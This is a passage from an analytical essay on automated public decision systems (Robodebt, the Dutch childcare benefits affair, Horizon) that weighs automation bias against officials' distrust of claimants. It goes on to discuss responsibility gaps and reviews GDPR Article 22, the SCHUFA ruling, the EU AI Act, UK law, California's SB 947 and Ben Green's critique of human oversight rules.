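Moving the burden of proof to recipients also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. Suppose 1,000 people receive letters, and 600 of them owe nothing. If 200 of those 600 send in the right payslips, the department will cancel their debts and keep 800 on its books. The other 400 who owe nothing may have moved house and never seen the letter, or worked for a business that has since closed. An official who treats silence as agreement will conclude that at least 80% of the debts were right, when the true figure is 40%.

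The Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", and changing the law would not have made it fair. If Parliament had passed a law that allowed averaging, the woman in the example would still have owed A$5,850 because she had been unemployed for half the year.

### The Dutch risk model and the recovery rules

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is often described as a scandal about an algorithm. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The national data protection authority later ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

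*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who reviewed these applications were given no reason for the high scores. An official who knows only that the computer gave a family a high risk score may keep looking until she finds something wrong. This makes it plausible that officials trusted the scores too readily, but it does not show how often they penalised a family they would otherwise have left alone.

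Officials selected some of the best-known victims without relying on the model's scores. In 2014, a team that suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the agency.

The recovery rules then turned minor problems into ruinous debts. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 80% of it, or €8,000. When officials check, she can prove only €9,900 of it. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 80% of €9,900, or €7,920, and repay €80. Under the all-or-nothing rule the authority applied, she would have to repay the full €8,000. Officials could also refuse a normal payment plan to parents they considered seriously at fault.

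The best argument that the rules did more harm than the model is that the mother would still have owed €8,000 if officials had chosen parents at random. Under a proportionate rule, the biased model would still have subjected her to an unfair check, but she would have owed only €80.

The model still affected who suffered. Suppose 10% of families in each of two groups of 10,000 have incomplete paperwork, and officials check 5% of one group but 10% of the other. If the checks are otherwise random, about 50 families in the first group and 100 in the second will face a demand. The proportionate rule cuts each group's total repayments by 99%, but families in the second group still face twice as many demands. Better rules would have prevented most of the financial ruin but not the discrimination.

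Dutch officials could cite the courts in defending the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce the amount it reclaimed. Before then, officials may have believed they had no choice. In its 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority.

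But this does not excuse how officials handled the Eindhoven families' case. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and members of parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. The memo is some evidence that officials defended the decisions out of convenience rather than credulity. However, it concerns their refusal to admit their own wrongdoing, so it has little bearing on whether they believed a computer.

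### Belief in the machine or distrust of people

In all three scandals, officials were ready to suspect the people they were judging. The Post Office admitted to "an assumption of postmaster fault". Robodebt treated a mismatch with the tax record as a sign that someone had concealed income. In Eindhoven, Dutch officials treated a family's use of a suspect agency as grounds for stopping its benefit. Officials may have trusted the output because it accused people they already distrusted, which resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among members of the public. Excessive trust in machines is therefore a misleading explanation on its own.

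Horizon can help separate these two attitudes because it produced false gains as well as false losses. Theft can explain a £3,000 shortfall at a branch, but it hardly explains a £3,000 surplus. Officials who examined both kinds of discrepancy would have had to consider human or computer error, while those looking only for thieves would have had no reason to think about the surpluses. When the inquiry publishes its remaining volumes, the Post Office's treatment of surpluses may be more revealing than what its executives remember believing.

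A public body can also start out defending a system because it trusts it, and continue because admitting an error has become harder. An investigator who believed Horizon in 2001 could have admitted a mistake and had only a few cases to reopen. By 2013, the same admission would have called hundreds of convictions into question and exposed the Post Office to enormous claims. As the consequences of being wrong grow, an organisation can become more reluctant to look for errors without anyone deciding to lie. Some of its staff may go on believing the system because colleagues who know better have not told them.

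Wiener's idea that people shift responsibility onto machines fits these events only in part. Horizon did let investigators rely on the accounts, the Post Office on Fujitsu's assurances, and the courts on the presumption. But the Post Office called the subpostmaster a thief rather than saying that the computer had decided to prosecute. Australian officials similarly blamed people who had not replied to their letters. Responsibility ended up with the accused, who had the least power to examine the system. The use of a computer made this easier because no particular person seemed to be making the accusation.

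The two explanations call for different remedies. If officials trust the system too much, an agency can show them how often it is wrong and train them to look for its typical mistakes. This will not help if they already suspect the system is wrong and prefer not to confirm it. In that case, someone outside the agency needs the power to obtain its records and publish the findings. The government had correct legal advice about Robodebt in 2014, but no one could make the departments act on it.

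### What scandals cannot show

A defender of automated decisions can fairly object that these cases are famous because they went so badly. If governments run 1,000 automated decision systems and three cause disasters, a history of those three will describe only false accusations and ignored warnings, even though the other 997 may work better than the officials they replaced. Calculating a failure rate requires counting the successes too. The scandals also do not show that paper systems would have done better. The Dutch recovery rule would have been just as harsh if clerks had applied it by hand.

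The same objection applies to ignored warnings. In any large organisation, somebody has probably written a memo predicting that a project will fail, but inquiries look for those memos only after a disaster. If ten projects each attract a warning and one collapses, the ignored memo from that project will look damning, even though ignoring the other nine did no harm. Whether officials were unreasonable depends on what they could have learned at the time. Robodebt's officials look unreasonable by that standard, because the warning came from the departments' own lawyers and concerned a question that another legal opinion could have settled. The response to the earliest complaints about Horizon is harder to judge, since a dishonest subpostmaster would also have blamed the software. Dishonesty became a less plausible explanation once hundreds of people who did not know one another had made similar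 complaints.

The known scandals may be unusually bad, but looking only at them can also leave out failures that have not yet been recognised. Subpostmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as they began to use it, but a court did not rule that they were right until 2019. For most of those years, a survey of public computer systems would have counted Horizon as a success. In October 2026, the British government announced an independent investigation into the software that post offices used before Horizon, more than 25 years after Horizon began to replace it.

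Random audits that include unchallenged decisions can show how often automated systems go wrong. To find out how often public bodies defend wrong output, researchers would also have to study agencies that backed down. For example, after HMRC wrongly stopped child benefit for thousands of parents in 2025, it apologised within weeks and said it would contact parents before suspending payments. Like the Post Office, HMRC had trusted faulty data, but nobody had been convicted and HMRC could correct most of the errors by restarting payments, so admitting the mistake was much easier for HMRC than for the Post Office.

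## Must a person answer for the decision?

Suppose the benefits software improves until it decides 99% of claims correctly, while the best officers decide 90% correctly. Following the software would spare many claimants a wrong decision. But a woman whose payment stops may want to know why, to tell someone that the money was a loan, and to have someone correct the decision. Some people think that accuracy doesn't settle who should decide, and that the agency owes her all of this however good the software is.

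A system that decides 99 of every 100 benefit claims correctly may still be wrong about a particular claimant, and if the agency gives no reason for stopping her payment, she can't tell whether hers is the exception. A reason may be her only way of finding out that the decision was wrong. If the decision was right, a reason won't restore her payment, but she will know what to declare next time. How much explanation people are owed also depends on what is at stake. A shop needn't explain why its website recommended a kettle, but an agency that stops someone's rent money has power over her that she can't avoid by going elsewhere.

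This argument doesn't yet show that a person has to make the decision, because somebody can answer for a decision without having made it. Many officers would also struggle to explain their own judgements, while a simple program could print the rule it applied and the transfer it counted.

### Notice and a hearing

In American law, due process requires an agency to notify people of a decision against them and give them an opportunity to be heard. An agency that wants to make a general rule usually has to consult the public. In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008) argued that automated systems both decide individual cases and make rules, without the protections required for either. A programmer who turns benefit rules into code has to decide what the vague parts mean, and may get the rules wrong. The public never has a chance to comment on the altered rule,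 and the letter notifying a claimant of the decision doesn't mention the change.

Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. A patient could have proved her income at a hearing and still lost, because the rule itself was wrong.

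Her remedies include an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision, and a requirement that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to test their software and let outsiders examine it. None of these remedies requires a person to make the original decision. According to an article excerpted by The Living Library, some government systems kept no audit trail, so nobody could review the law and facts behind their decisions.

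Errors in code also make a thorough hearing better value than a single claim would suggest, because the same error can affect many claimants. No agency would pay an expert £20,000 to find a faulty rule that cost one claimant £600. But if the rule has cost 1,000 claimants £600 each, the expert has uncovered £600,000 of mistakes.

In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to private scores, such as those lenders use. They argued that regulators should test scoring systems and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

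### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Even after a fair hearing, it may be unclear who is responsible for the mistake. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote that people have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. He thought this was wrong when the machine learns, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. In his view, society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

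But the agency can often predict how many mistakes its software will make, even if it can't predict which claimants will suffer them. If tests show that 17 of every 100 flags are wrong, and managers let the software stop payments anyway, they have chosen to stop payments wrongly for about 17 of every 100 people flagged, and they are responsible for that choice. Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than it appears, though it remains for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed.

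The law has also long dealt with unforeseeable harm through liability without fault. For example, the keeper of a dangerous animal may have to pay for an injury despite having taken every care. This compensates the victim without implying that the keeper is morally to blame, so Matthias's point about moral blame still stands. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) likewise treats the limits on predicting a learning robot as something that policies for assigning responsibility must take into account. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which is more a problem of power than of philosophy.

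*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the technology's reputation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom American regulations hold responsible for the aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does.

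The benefits officer could easily end up in this position. Her name is on the decision to stop the payment, although other people bought the software, designed the red label and assigned her forty claims a day.

But a person with limited control can still be partly at fault. Memex applies Elish's idea to the safety driver of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. American crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She did something wrong, but she bore nearly all the legal blame for a danger her employer had helped create. The idea of a crumple zone is more useful for asking who else could have prevented the accident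 than for excusing the operator.

### Holding the organisation liable

If the officer has so little control, perhaps nobody needs to be involved in individual decisions. The agency could let the software decide and be liable for every mistake. Companies already answer for machines in this way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

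Liability of this kind puts the cost on the organisation that chose the system and can change it, and gives it a reason to check files when checking costs less than the errors it prevents. Suppose 17 flags in 100 are wrong, and the agency must pay £500 to each person whose payment it wrongly stops. Each unchecked flag then costs the agency £85 on average. If reading a file takes £10 of an officer's time, reading pays for itself as long as it catches about one in eight of the wrong flags.

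The incentive depends on wronged people claiming compensation. If only one in ten gets it, the expected cost falls to £8.50 per flag, and the agency saves money by never opening a file. A public body also pays with public money, so its managers may hardly notice the cost, as the Post Office's long defence of Horizon suggests.

Compensation also doesn't give a claimant what she first wanted, which was to know why her payment stopped and to correct the mistake while she could still pay the rent. An organisation can meet those demands without putting a person into every decision, but it needs people who can explain the system, hear an objection and reverse the result. It should also have a named senior official who approved the software and answers for its error rate. Unlike the officer, that official can delay the system, pay for an audit or halve the caseload.

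### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

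The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone press a button, though the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had passed negative information about a woman to a third party, which refused her a loan. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

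If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one, and lenders generally don't know how it produces its scores. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid one, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

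Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of the factual finding. The same score might not count as one if banks often ignored it. The test therefore depends on how people behave, which makes the ruling unusually close to the research on reliance. It also makes Article 22 more likely to apply to more accurate scores, because banks have more reason to follow them. A bank could try to avoid this by occasionally overruling accurate scores, but that would help nobody.

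The ruling's implications are less clear for an office whose software flags cases for its own staff. The court was worried about a gap between two organisations, but here a single agency has both the score and the final decision. If officers followed 98 flags in 100, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. The agency could reply that the flags were usually right and that its officers had read each file. The follow rate alone can't show who is correct.

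In 2025 the same court ruled in another credit case that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The ruling comes close to requiring the reasons that Citron wanted.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build and supply AI systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide about jobs, credit and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match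 before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness is not always enough, since the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire warning knew they should check the other indicators. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) objects that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act places it on providers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people work. A software company can add a warning to the screen, but it doesn't decide how many claims an officer must clear by the evening. Another article of the Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

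None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main European protection against decisions made by a machine alone.

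### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a British agency could let software stop a housing payment more easily than a disability payment.

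The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This is a better test than asking whether a person took part, since an officer who presses a button without reading the file has still taken part. However, meaningful involvement is hard to prove afterwards from the office's records.

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, restricts how employers use automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss people. It was signed into law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on such a system for these decisions. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee must receive a written notice with the name of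 someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes a case where the check would work. Software analyzes timecards and reports that an employee is often absent, but her file shows that she is on protected leave. A reviewer who opens the file will see the mistake.

But the law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner recorded nothing for 90 minutes. A manager finds the same gap in the scanner log and confirms the decision. The scanner was broken, and the manager would have learned this by asking the worker or his supervisor. The law permits witness interviews but doesn't require them, and it doesn't give the worker a right to be heard before he loses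 his job.

In enforcement actions over this check, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system. This is a real advantage for workers, who seldom know how a manager reached a decision. But each violation carries a civil penalty of only $500, so 100 unlawful dismissals might cost $50,000, although officials who sue can also seek punitive damages. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that provision. The law is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring and promotion as well, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

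### Green's objection

Most of these laws rely on a person who can review the machine's output. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence, including the experiments and the bail studies, suggests that they usually can't. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) added that agencies buy algorithms to make up for human deficiencies and then ask humans to oversee them.

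Green also argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none. The rule makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency that couldn't defend its software on the merits can say that an officer always has the last word. The vendor can say the same, and both can blame the officer when something goes wrong, which makes her a moral crumple zone. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, describes people who stop worrying about an AI system once they hear that a human oversees it.

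Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The benefits agency, for instance, could test its software and its officers together on old claims. If the officers introduced more errors than they corrected, the agency could no longer cite them as a safeguard.

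This demand is sensible, but Green's proposal holds software to a stricter standard than people. The agency never had to prove that its officers were competent before letting them decide claims, and the judges in New York would probably have failed such a test. The stricter standard may leave claimants waiting years for a system that makes fewer mistakes. The agency should have to test its existing procedure on the same claims as the software and publish both results.

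Green also has stronger evidence that reviewers miss errors than that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. Experiments can show the first. Showing the second would require knowing what those agencies would have bought without the rules, and they might have bought the same software without having an officer review its output.

### What the rules are good for

A defender of the rules can accept most of what Green says about officers who check every case, because reviewing an objection is easier. Suppose the software stops 1,000 payments, 170 of them wrongly. An officer who rereads all 1,000 files and spots 30% of the errors corrects 51. If she also reverses more than 51 of the 830 correct decisions, or about 6%, she introduces more errors than she corrects.

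Now suppose the agency explains each decision, and 120 of the wrongly treated claimants object, along with 60 of the others. The same officer has only 180 files to read, and two-thirds of the decisions are wrong. If she again spots 30% of the errors, she corrects 36, and she can reverse up to 36 of the 60 correct decisions, or 60%, without adding more errors than she removes. She should also spot far more than 30%, since the claimants will have told her what to look for. One, for example, will have sent in a statement with the word "loan" on it. Most experiments on human checks leave out this information, because nobody in them speaks for the person the decision affects.

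The right to object can also expose faults that a reviewer of a single case would miss. The SCHUFA ruling came about because one woman asked about her score, and it applies to credit agencies throughout the EU.

The AI Act's text also answers part of Green's complaint. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to address risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so legislators didn't intend it to make up for a bad system. The article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could reasonably demand test results showing that they can, which would bring much of Green's proposal into the existing law.

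Objections don't protect everyone. In the example, 50 people wrongly lost their payments and never complained, perhaps because they were ill or didn't understand the letter. Robodebt's officials treated such silence as agreement. Even a successful objection comes too late for a claimant whose landlord has already evicted her. To protect these people, an agency has to find the software's mistakes before it stops anyone's payment, or keep paying people until it hears from them.
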